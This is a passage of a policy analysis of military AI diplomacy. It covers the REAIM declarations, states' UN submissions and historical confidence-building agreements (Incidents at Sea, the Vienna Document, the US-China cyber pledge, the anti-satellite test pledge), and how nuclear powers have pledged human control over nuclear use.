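On 5 February 2026, 35 of the 85 attending states (41%) signed the joint declaration, according to *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026). The share had been about three quarters in The Hague and 64% in Seoul. The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later listed 45 endorsers, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan, Pakistan, South Korea, Türkiye and Ukraine. The United States, China, Russia, India and Israel were not on the list.

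Attendees told Waldersee that some governments hesitated to sign joint texts because of tension between the United States and its European allies. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a prisoner's dilemma in which governments want responsible limits but fear accepting stricter limits than their adversaries accept. Yasmin Afina of UNIDIR, who advised the organisers, said some states were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies.

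Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Slovakia are missing from the Spanish list, although the European Union told the UN in 2025 that all its members had endorsed the first two REAIM texts and the Political Declaration. Afina's explanation fits these five states better than a wish to avoid a public difference with Washington. According to Bruun and colleagues, all five had co-sponsored the UN resolution on military AI that the United States voted against two months earlier. That resolution only arranged a discussion, whereas the *Pathways to Action* recommends how armies should behave. Fear of Russia could have strengthened the five states' reluctance, but it cannot be the whole reason, because Finland, Romania and Ukraine all endorsed the text.

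Geopolitechs summarises Jin Liang's explanation of the American and Chinese refusals. Jin, a reporter for the newspaper Beijing Daily, wrote that the United States did not want rules to slow its development of military AI or reduce its lead, and preferred to write rules within its own alliances. According to Jin, China considered "responsible use" too vague, feared that the text would entrench Western dominance and wanted room to catch up. Jin added that both countries doubted whether anyone could verify such rules. This is Jin's interpretation, and neither government has adopted it as an official reason.

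Parts of Jin's explanation are hard to reconcile with what the two countries did. Jin attributed the American refusal to a dislike of binding rules, but the text was not binding, and most of its endorsers were American allies or partners, the group Jin thought Washington preferred to work with. Vagueness did not stop China from signing the less specific text in The Hague in 2023. The change of administration is a simpler explanation for the American refusal, since the United States had turned against UN discussion of military AI a few months earlier. China's refusal is consistent with its long-standing preference for the UN, but that preference did not prevent it from signing in 2023 either.

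### Thirty-one national positions in one report

States that distrust joint texts can still publish their views side by side. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly asked the secretary-general to collect states' views on military AI, leaving autonomous weapons mostly to other talks. The resulting report, A/80/78, appeared in June 2025 with submissions from 31 states and from the European Union, the Red Cross, campaign groups, researchers and Microsoft. According to UNODA's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, the UN also posts late submissions.

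The United States is not among the 31. Bruun and colleagues note that 73 states answered a similar request about autonomous weapons a year earlier, which suggests that fewer governments have a developed position on the wider subject.

The report opens with a short summary that attributes most views to "several States" without naming them, which makes agreement look broader than it is. The summary suggests, for example, that states accept that international law applies to military AI. Russia calls this "generally accepted" for AI-based weapons, but Iran considers it premature to say that the law applies in full. A particular government's position can be found only in its own submission.

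The British and Russian contributions differ in almost every respect that a diplomat would notice.

| | United Kingdom | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human involvement" | Humans should have control, but each state chooses the method |
| New rules | Open to norms of behaviour, confidence-building measures and arms control agreements | "No convincing grounds" for new restrictions; even rules of conduct are premature |
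| REAIM | Co-hosted the 2024 summit and welcomes its progress | The summits are "divisive" |
| Preferred setting | Talks that include industry, universities and civil society | The UN expert group on autonomous weapons and the UN Disarmament Commission |
| Own documents | AI strategy, ethics policy and internal instructions | A 2022 concept paper of the armed forces |

The two governments are closer on substance than on diplomacy. Both say that existing law covers their weapons, that people stay responsible for using force and that the form of human control should vary. Russia rejects the phrase "context-appropriate human control", but it holds that states may choose the method of control and that "direct control need not be the only option", which gives governments at least as much freedom as the phrase it rejects.

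Reading the two together reveals one difference that matters in practice. Russia says that "a human operator or an upper-level control system" must be able to intervene and switch a weapon off. This wording seems to allow a computer to supervise ten air defence batteries, with the power to shut any of them down, while the duty officer is asleep, provided that an official gave the original order. Under the British policy, the computer could not substitute for human involvement, though Britain does not say whether the officer would have to be awake. A diplomat could raise both points as questions at a meeting, so a collection of positions can improve a dialogue even if nobody believes everything in it.

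Several governments told the United Nations that publication or dialogue was itself a way to reduce risk. Norway encouraged states to write and publish national strategies and policy documents on military AI. Indonesia wanted them to share their policies and, "where appropriate", their capabilities. Britain suggested new communication channels and ways of being more open, so that states would be less likely to misinterpret one another. Russia said states could build confidence by exchanging information about how they apply the UN expert group's 2019 guidelines.

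Pakistan went furthest, proposing that the secretary-general keep a catalogue of military AI capabilities and risks, based on information states volunteer. It suggested that a UN register of military uses might follow, but for the moment preferred to work through existing forums. Unlike a joint declaration, a register would let everyone see which states had left their entries blank. But states would also find it harder to fill in honestly. Pakistan's rivals, for example, would read its entry before deciding what to put in theirs.

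The secretary-general, António Guterres, recommended confidence-building measures at the regional level. Southeast Asian defence ministers had already adopted a joint statement in February 2025, promising to exchange information on military AI and promote its accountable use. Regional statements attract less attention than global ones, but they are read by neighbouring states whose ships and aircraft encounter each other.

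### A common standard, or the authors' own habits

Supporters of joint publication argue that it sets a standard. A defence ministry with no policy on AI can start from the agreed measures, and common wording makes it easier to notice when a state departs from that standard.

Some wording has clearly spread. The Blueprint's sentence on nuclear weapons reappears almost word for word in Chile's and South Korea's 2025 submissions to the UN. But South Korea hosted the summit that produced the sentence, and neither country has nuclear weapons, so repeating it did not restrict their own forces. Britain, which has nuclear weapons and helped create the formula in 2022, told the UN only that it would maintain "human political control" of them, which could mean little more than that a politician gives the order.

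Similar national policies are weak evidence that a joint text produced them. In 2021, two years before the first joint text, Singapore announced that its military AI should be responsible, reliable, robust and safe. Engineers and lawyers in different countries often reach the same conclusions independently because they face the same risks, such as untested software.

Critics reply that a joint text makes its drafters' existing practices the standard. The Political Declaration is open to this objection. The Pentagon revised its directive in January 2023, and the first version of the Declaration followed three weeks later. Both include "appropriate care", rigorous testing and operator training, and neither prohibits any type of weapon, so the United States could lead by example without changing much. If journalists later found that its officers approved AI-recommended targets after a few seconds'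 thought, it could answer that it had trained the officers and tested the software, as the Declaration recommends.

In its submission, Egypt wanted states to concentrate on the riskiest uses, such as selecting targets. It also warned that some governments may claim in their doctrine to keep human control while making their weapons more autonomous. A text that applies the same ten measures to all military AI does not rule this out.

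China's version of the criticism, that such texts hold back countries still catching up, is less convincing. The Declaration does not stop anyone from buying or building a system. Testing is expensive for a small army, but an army that cannot afford to test a weapon is also most at risk from it. The objection has more force against the Blueprint's passage on "irresponsible actors", because the states with the technology would probably decide who those actors were. Russia and Iran go further and reject "responsible" as a standard. Iran would replace it with "peaceful", which is no more precise and is hard to apply to weapons.

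The UN talks on autonomous weapons provide evidence for both sides. According to Bruun and colleagues, most states there came to support the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment" in 2025, after years of argument over "meaningful human control". The Dutch chair had introduced the new phrase as a compromise. It gave governments a common vocabulary, which supporters of joint texts count as a success. But the phrase is close to what Britain, the Netherlands and the United States were already saying, and the American delegation still denied that such control was a legal requirement.

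A joint text can give a ministry without rules a useful standard, but it may require little of the states that wrote it. A rival will mainly want to know whether those states had to give anything up. The February 2023 clause on deactivating systems would have required a change from any state with a weapon it could not switch off. The version that about 55 states later endorsed mentions deactivation only as an example.

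## What earlier pledges and exchanges achieved outside AI

States have made promises and exchanged information about ships, troops, computer networks and satellites for much longer than about military AI. They kept many of these promises, but it is harder to establish whether they acted as they did because of them. A government that promises not to do something it never intended to do can have a perfect record of compliance without giving anything up.

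### States promise what they already intend to do

Political scientists have studied this problem most closely in finance, where records cover many countries over decades. Members of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) can accept Article VIII of its founding treaty, which commits them not to restrict payments for current transactions such as imports. If a company owes a foreign supplier for machinery, its government must let it obtain the foreign currency to pay. Accepting the article is voluntary but permanent, and the IMF rarely punishes a state that breaks it.

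Simmons (2000) argued in *International Law and State Behavior* that signing Article VIII of the IMF's Articles of Agreement makes a state less likely to restrict international payments, because doing so after signing would damage its reputation. After controlling for economic conditions, Simmons estimated that signing reduced the likelihood of restrictions by up to 27 percentage points.

*Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein 2005) reanalyzes the same data, which cover up to 133 states from 1967 to 1997, and reaches a different conclusion. States restricted payments in 26% of the years when Article VIII bound them and in 76% of the years when it did not. But much of the change came before states signed. Among those that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% in about the four years before they signed. The IMF encouraged governments to sign once they had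 lifted most of their restrictions, so a signature partly certified what a state had already done.

This resembles a drug trial in which people choose whether to take the drug. Researchers can adjust for measured differences, such as economic growth, but no dataset records how sincerely a government believes in open markets. The reanalysis therefore used a model to estimate whether unmeasured reasons for signing were also reasons for complying. With this correction, signing reduced the probability of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a state had lifted them, and by almost nothing after that.

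Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can attract states already willing to comply and also hold them to their promise. A government may lift its restrictions early because it plans to sign and wants to be sure it can comply, in which case the treaty deserves some credit for the fall in restrictions before signing. They also traced most of the gap between the two estimates to other changes in the model, such as its treatment of time. In their own test, they paired signatories with similar non-signatories that had restricted payments equally often over the previous four years.

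| Comparison | How much less likely signatories were to restrict payments |
|---|---|
| Raw difference | 50 points |
| Simmons, allowing for measured conditions | Up to 27 points |
| von Stein, allowing for hidden reasons too | 13 points in the first year, then almost none |
| Simmons and Hopkins, matched pairs | 24 points in the year after signing |

The last estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 43 points. Simmons and Hopkins found matches for only 42 to 47 of their 66 signing states, and matching cannot remove hidden differences between the two states in a pair. *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science* (Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues, 2018) later repeated the analysis with fewer statistical assumptions and found that both sides were partly right. States that signed were already more inclined to comply, and signing constrained them further. The constraint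 was smaller than Simmons first estimated but lasted longer.

The promise therefore probably changed behaviour, but simply comparing signatories with other states would have exaggerated its effect by a factor of two to four. Researchers could work this out only because they had 3,100 yearly observations. A security pledge usually provides a single case with patchy records, so judging its effect depends heavily on when any change happened and what the states would otherwise have done.

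### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the late 1960s, American and Soviet ships bumped each other, and ships and aircraft of both navies made threatening manoeuvres, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The United States proposed talks in 1968, the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970, and the two countries signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972. The agreement required captains to avoid collisions, stay out of the other navy's formations and not simulate attacks by aiming guns at its ships. It did not require either navy to give up ships or weapons. A 1973 protocol extended protection to merchant ships.

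The number of incidents "dropped off substantially" in the first decade, according to the Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016). John Lehman, the US navy secretary, said in 1985 that incidents had become far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. The size of the fall is hard to establish. A book by the historian David Winkler lists more than 300 reportable incidents since 1972, according to the Naval Historical Foundation's *Incidents at Sea*. That is about seven a year up to 2016, but the total includes encounters with Chinese ships. Officers also had more reason to report incidents once they had a regular meeting at which to raise them. Comparing such totals with the 1960s would therefore probably understate the improvement.

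The annual meetings provide better evidence than the totals. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes how they continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In April 1980, the United States counted six Soviet violations in eight days while the USS Harlan County was observing a Soviet exercise in the Barents Sea. Two more incidents followed. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the annual review, due in Moscow on 12 May. A Pentagon legal adviser objected that the Soviets might then call the agreement broken and demand to renegotiate it, and that the review was the proper place to complain. The Americans went to Moscow but refused the usual lavish entertainment. This offended their hosts, who kept pointing out that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

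At a 1983 news conference, Lehman said that when a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next review meeting, "and those practices stopped". He said the Soviets also complained about how American fighters approached Soviet bombers, and that the US Navy then changed its procedures. Lehman was not a neutral witness, because his own navy ran the process. But if his account is accurate, a general improvement in relations cannot easily explain the changes, since relations were very poor in the early 1980s and specific practices stopped after specific complaints.

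Other factors could explain part of the long-term fall. The U.S. Naval Institute reports that Winkler blamed the earlier incidents on the Soviet naval build-up, the Vietnam War and the closeness of the two fleets. American forces left Vietnam soon after the agreement, which removed one cause. But the Soviet fleet remained large and active, so the navies still had many chances to collide. In October 1973, during the Arab–Israeli war, both had large fleets in the eastern Mediterranean and avoided a serious clash.

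UNCLOS Debate's *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, which opposes such an agreement with China, points out that the Americans and Soviets also shared an interest in moving their ships freely across the world's oceans. The Soviet Navy gained prestige from the US-Soviet agreement because the US Navy treated it as an equal, and wanting to keep its place at the meetings gave it a reason to follow the rules.

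The United States and China made a similar agreement in 1998, with weaker results. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the negotiators kept many provisions of the 1972 U.S.-Soviet agreement and the confidential annual meetings, but left out the special signals that ships used to tell each other what they were doing. Three years later, there was a fatal collision between U.S. and Chinese military aircraft near Hainan. A disagreement over what foreign military ships and aircraft may do within 200 nautical miles of a coast probably explains the weaker results better than the missing signals do. Meetings about safe distances can't settle whether the aircraft should be there.

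The agreement with Moscow had a similar limit. Its 1972 rules applied to the high seas, but in February 1988 two Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American warships that were asserting a right to pass through Soviet territorial waters in the Black Sea. The Soviet Navy did not always follow the rules on the high seas either. The Naval Historical Foundation reports that it tried to interfere with American and Japanese recovery operations after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in September 1983.

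Close encounters became more common again in the 2010s. Stars and Stripes' *Navy chief Russia US affirm safety at sea pact amid increased incidents* (2016) reported two involving American warships in the Mediterranean within a month. American officers complained at that year's annual meeting, in Naples. Both governments reaffirmed the agreement, but better rules would not prevent a Russian pilot from buzzing a destroyer on orders. The agreement worked best when both navies wanted to avoid accidents, and less well when one government used the risk of an accident to send a message.

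### The Vienna Document

Of the four cases, the Vienna Document provides for the most openness. OSCE members exchange data on their forces every December and give notice of large exercises. Each country must also accept up to three inspections a year, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document*. Inspectors look for notable military activity in an area, while separate evaluation visits check whether a unit matches the data its government supplied. *Vienna Document* on Kris Yotam's wiki, a copy of a Wikipedia article, gives averages of 90 inspections and 45 evaluation visits a year between 1992 and 2012.

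If those averages are right, officers made about 2,800 trips to check on other states' forces in 21 years. Most European states had no plans to attack each other then, so the trips mainly confirmed what governments already believed. That has some value, because a government that knows a neighbour's normal routine can recognise a departure from it. But the end of the Cold War and a separate treaty that limited tanks and aircraft also contributed much to the calm of those years.

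Under the procedure for unusual military activity, any member worried by another's troop movements can demand an explanation, which is due within 48 hours. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the member can call a meeting with the other state and then a meeting of all members. Ukraine used this procedure against Russia in three crises.

| Request | Russia's response | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | No detailed information; observers kept out of Crimea | Annexation of Crimea and war in eastern Ukraine |
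| April 2021 | No explanation | Russia announced a withdrawal but left much equipment near the border |
| February 2022 | A late denial; absent from the meetings | Full-scale invasion |

Kyiv Post's *Ukraine triggers risk reduction measure through OSCE* reports how the American mission to the OSCE described the 2014 response. In 2021 Russia insisted that it had no obligation to explain itself but accepted a Swiss inspection in two regions near Ukraine, according to the Arms Control Association. European Union members also drew up recommendations for Russia in April, but Ukraine's envoy said in Ukrinform's *Russia demonstrates total disregard for OSCE principles* that Moscow never followed them. Russia stopped admitting inspectors in early 2022, before the invasion.

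Ukraine made its last request to Russia on 11 February 2022. The deadline passed without an answer, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine calls for urgent OSCE meeting after Russia ignores Kyiv request*. On 14 February Russia formally replied that it was not conducting any significant activity that required notice and would not attend the talks (Interfax's *Ukraine initiates joint session of OSCE Permanent Council, Security Cooperation Forum*). Of the 57 OSCE members, 44 met without it. At a second meeting two days later, Ukraine expressed regret that Russia had stayed away again, according to its statement published by the OSCE. Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February, 13 days after the request.

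Other governments learned little from Russia's refusal. Russia had also refused in April 2021, when no invasion followed, so they could not tell from a refusal alone whether it was making a threat or preparing an attack. They learned much more about the build-up from satellite images and American intelligence than from the procedure. Ukraine could at least show other states that it had asked and that Russia had not given a proper answer, which may have helped Ukraine win support but did not make it safer.

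Belarus behaved differently but gave its neighbours no better warning. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had asked about a large joint exercise that Russian and Belarusian forces were holding in Belarus. Belarus attended the meeting on 14 February, although *Statement by the delegation of Belarus* (2022) denied that the procedure applied. Lithuania's delegation to the OSCE (2022) welcomed Belarus's willingness to talk but warned that the process works only if the responding state gives fully transparent answers. Ten days later, Russian troops who had gone to Belarus for the exercise crossed into Ukraine and advanced on Kyiv. Attending the meeting had committed Belarus to nothing, and a government reassured by its attendance would have been seriously mistaken.

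The Vienna Document was meant to prevent wars that begin because one side misreads a military exercise, and nobody can count the misreadings it prevented. It would therefore be unfair to judge it only by a war that Russia chose to start. It was also already in decline before that war. The German Federal Foreign Office says that Russia had blocked its regular update since 2016, and SIPRI says that by the end of 2021 the wider system of European arms control was suffering from violations, suspensions and withdrawals. The document's failure still reveals a weakness in any voluntary exchange, because a state can stop taking part when others most need the information.

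### The US–China agreement on commercial cyber theft

On 25 September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal intellectual property for commercial gain. The agreement did not cover spying for military or political purposes. Nine months later, Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S.* (2016) reported that breaches by groups based in China had fallen by 90% in two years, and that American security executives and government advisers thought China was keeping its promise.

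The figures came from *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the American security company FireEye on 72 groups that it suspected of operating from China or supporting its interests. FireEye counted 262 successful intrusions by these groups from early 2013 to mid-2016, 182 of them into the networks of American organisations. The monthly number of active intrusions began to fall in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. It dropped further just before Xi's visit in September 2015, perhaps because Beijing wanted to avoid bad publicity.

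FireEye concluded that the agreement was one in a longer series of changes. Xi was centralizing control of military hacking and punishing officials who used state resources for their own purposes. Security companies had exposed Chinese operations in detail. In May 2014 the United States charged five Chinese officers with hacking American companies, and in 2015 it prepared sanctions. The decline in Chinese hacking began just after the charges, but this doesn't prove that they caused it. FireEye had published the best-known exposure itself, so it had some interest in believing that exposure works.

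The coming agreement may have caused some of the earlier fall, as Simmons and Hopkins suggest for the IMF treaty. This is plausible for the weeks before the visit, when both governments knew that hacking would be on the agenda, but not for mid-2014, when no such deal was in sight. If American pressure produced both the fall and the promise, the episode is better evidence that threats work than that confidence-building does. The agreement may still have helped by giving Beijing a dignified way to accept a change it was already making.

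The fall may also be smaller than it looks. FireEye could see only networks it had access to, mostly its customers', and careful intruders leave less to find. Between September 2015 and June 2016, it still observed 13 groups breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. In one case, intruders collected files on navigation software at an American technology company. Such software could guide a missile or improve a commercial product, and FireEye could not tell which use the thieves intended. The agreement prohibited only commercial theft, so detecting an intrusion did not prove a breach.

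American officials later concluded that the theft had resumed. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said China was well outside the bounds of the agreement. The next month the Justice Department charged two Chinese men with stealing data from dozens of companies in a campaign that had continued into 2018. It said they had worked with China's Ministry of State Security. China denied the accusations. Many analysts think hacking had moved from army units to this ministry and its contractors, who were harder to detect, which would explain part of China's apparent restraint.

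The agreement provided for ministers to discuss cybercrime twice a year, and they had met three times by December 2016. The Trump administration held one session of a successor dialogue in October 2017, and the talks then lapsed. Unlike the navies, the two governments had not kept their dispute within a specialist channel, and by then they were heading for a trade war in which the theft of technology was one of the main American complaints.

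### The pledge against destructive anti-satellite tests

In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile launched from the ground. The strike created more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track, and the crew of the International Space Station took shelter in their spacecraft. On 18 April 2022 Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would not conduct destructive anti-satellite missile tests, and invited other states to make the same commitment.

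In April 2022 the United States pledged not to conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles. Canada made the same pledge within weeks, and New Zealand, Japan, Germany, Britain and South Korea followed later that year. By late 2023, 37 states had made the pledge, including the United States and every EU member. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution calling on all states to join them, by 155 votes to 9 with 9 abstentions. China and Russia voted against it, and India abstained.

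Only the United States, Russia, China and India have destroyed satellites with such missiles, and of these only the United States made the pledge. None of the other 36 states that pledged had carried out a destructive test, and none was known to be planning one. Luxembourg, for example, had no such weapon. These states would almost certainly have behaved the same way without the pledge, which makes this a very clear case of the selection problem.

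The American pledge mattered more, but the United States also gave up little by making it. It had already shown in 2008 that it could hit a satellite, and it has the most to lose from debris because it depends on satellites more than any other country does. It also kept its weapons, and it can still test most of the system without creating debris by firing a missile at an empty point in space. The pledge does not cover lasers, jamming or attacks by other satellites. Russia and China objected that it did not restrict the development or possession of anti-satellite weapons.

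No state is known to have destroyed a satellite with a missile in the three years after the pledge, but such events were already rare. There were four from 2007 to 2021, or about one every four years. If they happened at random at that rate, any three-year period would have a 45% chance of having none. None happened in the 11 years between February 2008 and March 2019, when no pledge existed. At the old rate, the chance of seeing none after the pledge would fall to 5% only after about 11 years.

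The number of followers is therefore a poor measure of success. Even among the 155 states that voted for the resolution, fewer than a quarter had made the pledge themselves a year later, although nearly all of them would have given up nothing by making it. The pledge might matter more in future. If China or India planned a destructive test, its diplomats could warn that most of the world had voted against such tests. If the American military wanted one, it would first have to persuade its own government to break a public promise. Everyone would also know within hours of a test, because many countries and companies track debris.

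### What made the difference

Of these agreements, the naval one most plausibly changed what states do. The cyber agreement shows that such a change may not last, and the Vienna Document shows that it can fail in a crisis. The anti-satellite pledge has not yet been seriously tested.

| Measure | Can others see a breach? | Regular meetings | Cost of complying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval agreement | Yes, at once | Annual, between navies | Low, with a benefit to both |
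| Vienna Document | Troops yes, intentions no | Annual, plus inspections | Low in peacetime, high for a state preparing to attack |
| Cyber agreement | Often late, and the purpose stays hidden | Twice a year at first, then lapsed | High for a state that profits from theft |
| Anti-satellite pledge | Yes, within hours | None of its own | Very low for nearly all who joined |

A visible breach gives the two sides something definite to discuss, although visibility does not ensure compliance, as Ukraine's experience shows. An American admiral could name the ship, the date and the manoeuvre, whereas an American official who complained about hacking had to prove who had done it and why, often by revealing how the United States had found out. This may be why annual meetings helped the navies more than ministerial meetings helped the cyber agreement.

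States keep promises that require little of them, but for that reason their compliance reveals little. The naval rules required captains to stop things they were doing, but were easy to keep because each navy gained more from the other's restraint than it lost by its own. The anti-satellite pledge required almost nobody to stop anything. The cyber agreement required China to give up something valuable, while the United States gave up nothing in return because, by its own account, it was not stealing information for its companies.

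Four cases are too few to show which of these conditions matters most, especially as the naval agreement had nearly all of them. The American and Soviet navies also had a strong common interest that the United States and China only partly share. Enforcement, however, does not seem to have been decisive. Lonergan observes that the new US–China dialogue on AI has no means of enforcement or verification, but the 1972 agreement had none either, apart from what the crews could see for themselves.

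An agreement on uncrewed ships and aircraft would have most of the naval agreement's advantages, since foreign crews can watch these craft and naval officers could discuss them at meetings they already hold. But a Soviet captain could obey a new instruction the same day, whereas engineers may have to rewrite and retest an uncrewed boat's software. A complaint may therefore take longer to produce a change, so a rival should not treat every repeated fault as bad faith.

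AI that recommends targets to a commander is much closer to the cyber case, because outsiders can rarely see how officers use it. A promise that people will check every target is also easier to keep in peacetime than in war, when an army that checks 50 targets an hour may face one that strikes 500. The states that made the promise would then have a strong reason to drop it, as Russia dropped its obligations under the Vienna Document.

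Miotto cites research on cyber measures which found that even states that distrust each other are likely to exchange information about their doctrines and how their forces are organised, but unlikely to let each other observe exercises. Rivals may well do the same with military AI.

The IMF also screened countries more strictly than a pledge that any state can join at once. It examined a country's policy and usually waited until the restrictions had gone, so others could learn something from a signature even if it constrained nobody. States can endorse a text on military AI without passing any such test. If two navies agreed on rules for uncrewed boats, they could avoid the uncertainty surrounding the 1972 agreement by both counting their close encounters the same way for a year or two before the rules took effect.

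## Whether published positions have changed military AI practice

After the naval agreement of 1972, American officers could name manoeuvres that the Soviet Navy had stopped making. Evidence of that kind is harder to find for military AI. The number of states that use similar language, which supporters of published positions often cite, does not show that practice has changed. A government can repeat a phrase without writing a policy, write a policy without changing how it buys or tests weapons, and improve its tests without changing how its forces behave in war. Each of these steps is harder for outsiders to observe than the one before.

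| Outcome | Evidence that it happened | Evidence that published positions caused it |
|---|---|---|
| Other states repeat the words | Strong for nuclear weapons | Moderate for the wording, weak for the view behind it |
| States write national policies | Moderate | Weak |
| Militaries change how they buy or test AI | Moderate for the United States | Moderate for its own directive, very weak for joint declarations |
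| Forces act differently in war | Very weak | Very weak |

The grades describe the public evidence, so a low grade may only mean that a change is out of sight.

### How the nuclear pledge spread

The pledge that people will control the use of nuclear weapons is the best case for the influence of published positions, because states have repeated it in public documents whose wording anyone can compare. In January 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the US government, recommended that key states affirm that only people may authorise the use of nuclear weapons. In June 2022 Britain promised to keep "human political control" of its own weapons and encouraged other nuclear powers to make similar commitments. The United States, Britain and France issued their joint statement that August. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons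 Use at a Glance* collects what the nuclear powers have said since.

| State | Main statements | What people are to control |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2022, 2024, 2026 | Informing and carrying out the president's decision |
| Britain and France | 2022; France recalled it in 2026 | The same, for their own leaders' decisions |
| China | 2024, with the United States; 2025 white paper | The decision to use nuclear weapons; "all relevant weapons systems" |
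| Russia | 2026 | Human judgement plays "a decisive role" in the nuclear field |
| India | 2026 | Decisions about nuclear weapons |
| Pakistan | Reply to a UN request for views | Supports other states' commitments on nuclear use |

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have backed some version of the idea since 2022. The fact sheet has no entry for the other two, Israel and North Korea.

The versions differ in strength. In the Pentagon's 2012 terminology, a person is "in the loop" if a weapon cannot attack a target until the person selects and authorises it. A person "on the loop" can only stop an attack that the machine has already begun. The American pledge uses "in the loop", while China's promise of human control over the decision is looser. If a computer would launch missiles unless a leader cancelled the order within five minutes, the leader would only be on the loop, but the arrangement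 could still arguably count as human control.

The spread of these words is not strong evidence of influence, because there is little sign that any of the governments had previously wanted to automate the decision. A year before Xi and Biden made their statement, Saltini (2023), in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, reported on a European Leadership Network project that commissioned studies of Chinese, French, Russian and British thinking and brought together experts from all five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). All five emphasised human oversight and accepted the idea of keeping people in the loop, although Saltini could not tell how far they meant the same thing by it.

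Saltini's research came after the 2022 pledge, so the pledge may already have shaped what the Chinese and Russian experts said. But nuclear powers have their own reasons for holding this view. They have spent decades on codes and procedures that stop an officer from launching a missile without orders, and they also fear an unauthorized launch by software. Even Perimeter, the Soviet system for retaliating after an attack had killed the leadership, reportedly left the last step to officers in a bunker.

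The pledge does seem to have influenced how states express the view. Pakistan is the clearest case, because it mentioned that some states had made public commitments and urged all nuclear-weapon states to endorse the principle. It is unclear whether Pakistan was including itself, since the NPT reserves the term "nuclear-weapon states" for five other countries. China's 2024 wording came after a public American request, whereas its 2025 white paper used its own wording, a general sentence about human responsibility and "relevant weapons systems".

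The American version has also outlasted a change of government. In 2022 it required a person in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision on nuclear use. A clause Congress passed for the 2025 fiscal year protects only the "positive human actions" needed to carry out the president's decisions, so software alone could inform them. In May 2026 the Trump administration promised to keep a person in the loop "in all cases" for both informing and executing decisions. The new wording sounds firmer but omits "all actions critical", so having one analyst read a computer's summary before it reaches the president might be enough.

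Still, the administration showed it was willing to abandon positions it disliked when it voted against the UN's general resolution on military AI and refused to sign the 2026 REAIM text, but it kept this pledge. The pledge may have survived because it constrains presidents so little, since no president wants to give the decision to a machine.

### Nuclear powers against their own words

No nuclear-armed state voted for the UN General Assembly resolution endorsing the principle in December 2025. *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which Mexico proposed, demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications, the sensors, networks and procedures through which leaders learn of an attack and give orders. It takes note of the US–China statement and of the French and British pledge, and calls for similar declarations from others. The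 resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, the United States, Britain, France, Russia, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and China, India and Pakistan abstained.

France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered after the committee vote and also on behalf of the United States and Britain, objected that the resolution did not sufficiently reflect AI's potential benefits. The three governments then repeated their pledge. Russia thought the nuclear powers should discuss the matter among themselves first. Pakistan complained that the resolution overlooked risks outside command systems and differences in how nuclear powers manage and disclose their arrangements.

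A government could honour its pledge and still have reasons to reject the resolution. The three Western powers had promised human control of critical actions, while the resolution covers the whole command system, including parts that may run automatically without much danger, such as software that reroutes a message when a cable fails. It also urges nuclear powers to publish policies "affirming and operationalizing" human control and to inform international forums, as far as national security allows, about how they carry them out. This would have given other states more than a statement of intent to examine. The vote suggests that nuclear powers are willing to state the principle but much more reluctant to let others decide what it requires.

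The resolution's supporters were not fully satisfied either. In an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), Egypt regretted that Mexico gave up much of the text's ambition to win over the nuclear powers, which rejected it anyway. Switzerland voted in favour but thought the text did not address what human control specifically requires for nuclear weapons. Japan, which relies on American nuclear protection, abstained because it wanted a better balance between AI's risks and opportunities.

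The same thing happened on a smaller scale in May 2026, at the NPT's five-yearly review conference. One draft of the final document called for the "full and effective maintenance at all times of human control". *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra 2026) reports that the idea initially had unusually broad support, including from South Korea, Switzerland and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries. Russia objected that the reference was unnecessary. *One Day To Go* (Elbahtimy 2026) compares that draft with the next, which mentioned only "discussions on risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies". The conference ended without agreeing on any final document.

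Russia's own report to that conference described human judgement as decisive in its nuclear forces, so Russia was refusing to accept from others a principle it had published itself. Sethi and Samudra conclude that the nuclear-armed states want to keep human control as a bargaining chip. This explanation fits Russia better than the United States, which volunteered its "in all cases" promise the same month without asking for anything in return. InDepthNews also reports that Russia alone had opposed the language in earlier drafts.

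If Bessent's account of the November summit in Shenzhen is right, the principle now covers major military operations as well as nuclear weapons. AsiaOne also mentions "other safeguards" in the understanding but names none. China has published nothing as specific, so for now this counts only as a change in American statements.

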